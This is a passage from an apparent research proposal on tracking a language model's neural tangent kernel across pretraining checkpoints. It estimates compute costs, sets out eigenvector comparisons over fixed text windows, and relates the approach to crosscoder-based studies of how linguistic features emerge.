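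The computation would be manageable, and small compared with pretraining. If Lanczos iteration took 60 rounds per layer in an 18-layer model, each checkpoint would need 1,080 kernel products. On 1,024 windows of 64 tokens, that means running forward and backward passes on about 71 million tokens.

The experiment should use the same windows and labels at every checkpoint. The entries of each eigenvector would then refer to the same texts, so eigenvectors from different checkpoints could be compared directly even though the weights had changed. Because some eigenvalues are nearly equal, the comparison should use groups of eigenvectors. It should also include the untrained network and track the principal components and the model's own noun probabilities alongside the kernel. The main question would be whether the kernel's noun direction appears before the model's predictions distinguish nouns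 from other words, as in silent alignment.

If the model trained with Adam, one would also need the saved optimiser state, because the kernel that governs its learning depends on Adam's step sizes.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks linguistic features over pretraining without using the kernel. It trains a crosscoder, a type of SAE that learns one shared set of features for the activations of several checkpoints, with separate weights for each checkpoint. The size of a feature's output weights at a checkpoint indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents it. Comparing when a grammatical feature appears in a crosscoder and in the kernel would show whether the kernel changes before or after the model's activations start to represent the feature.
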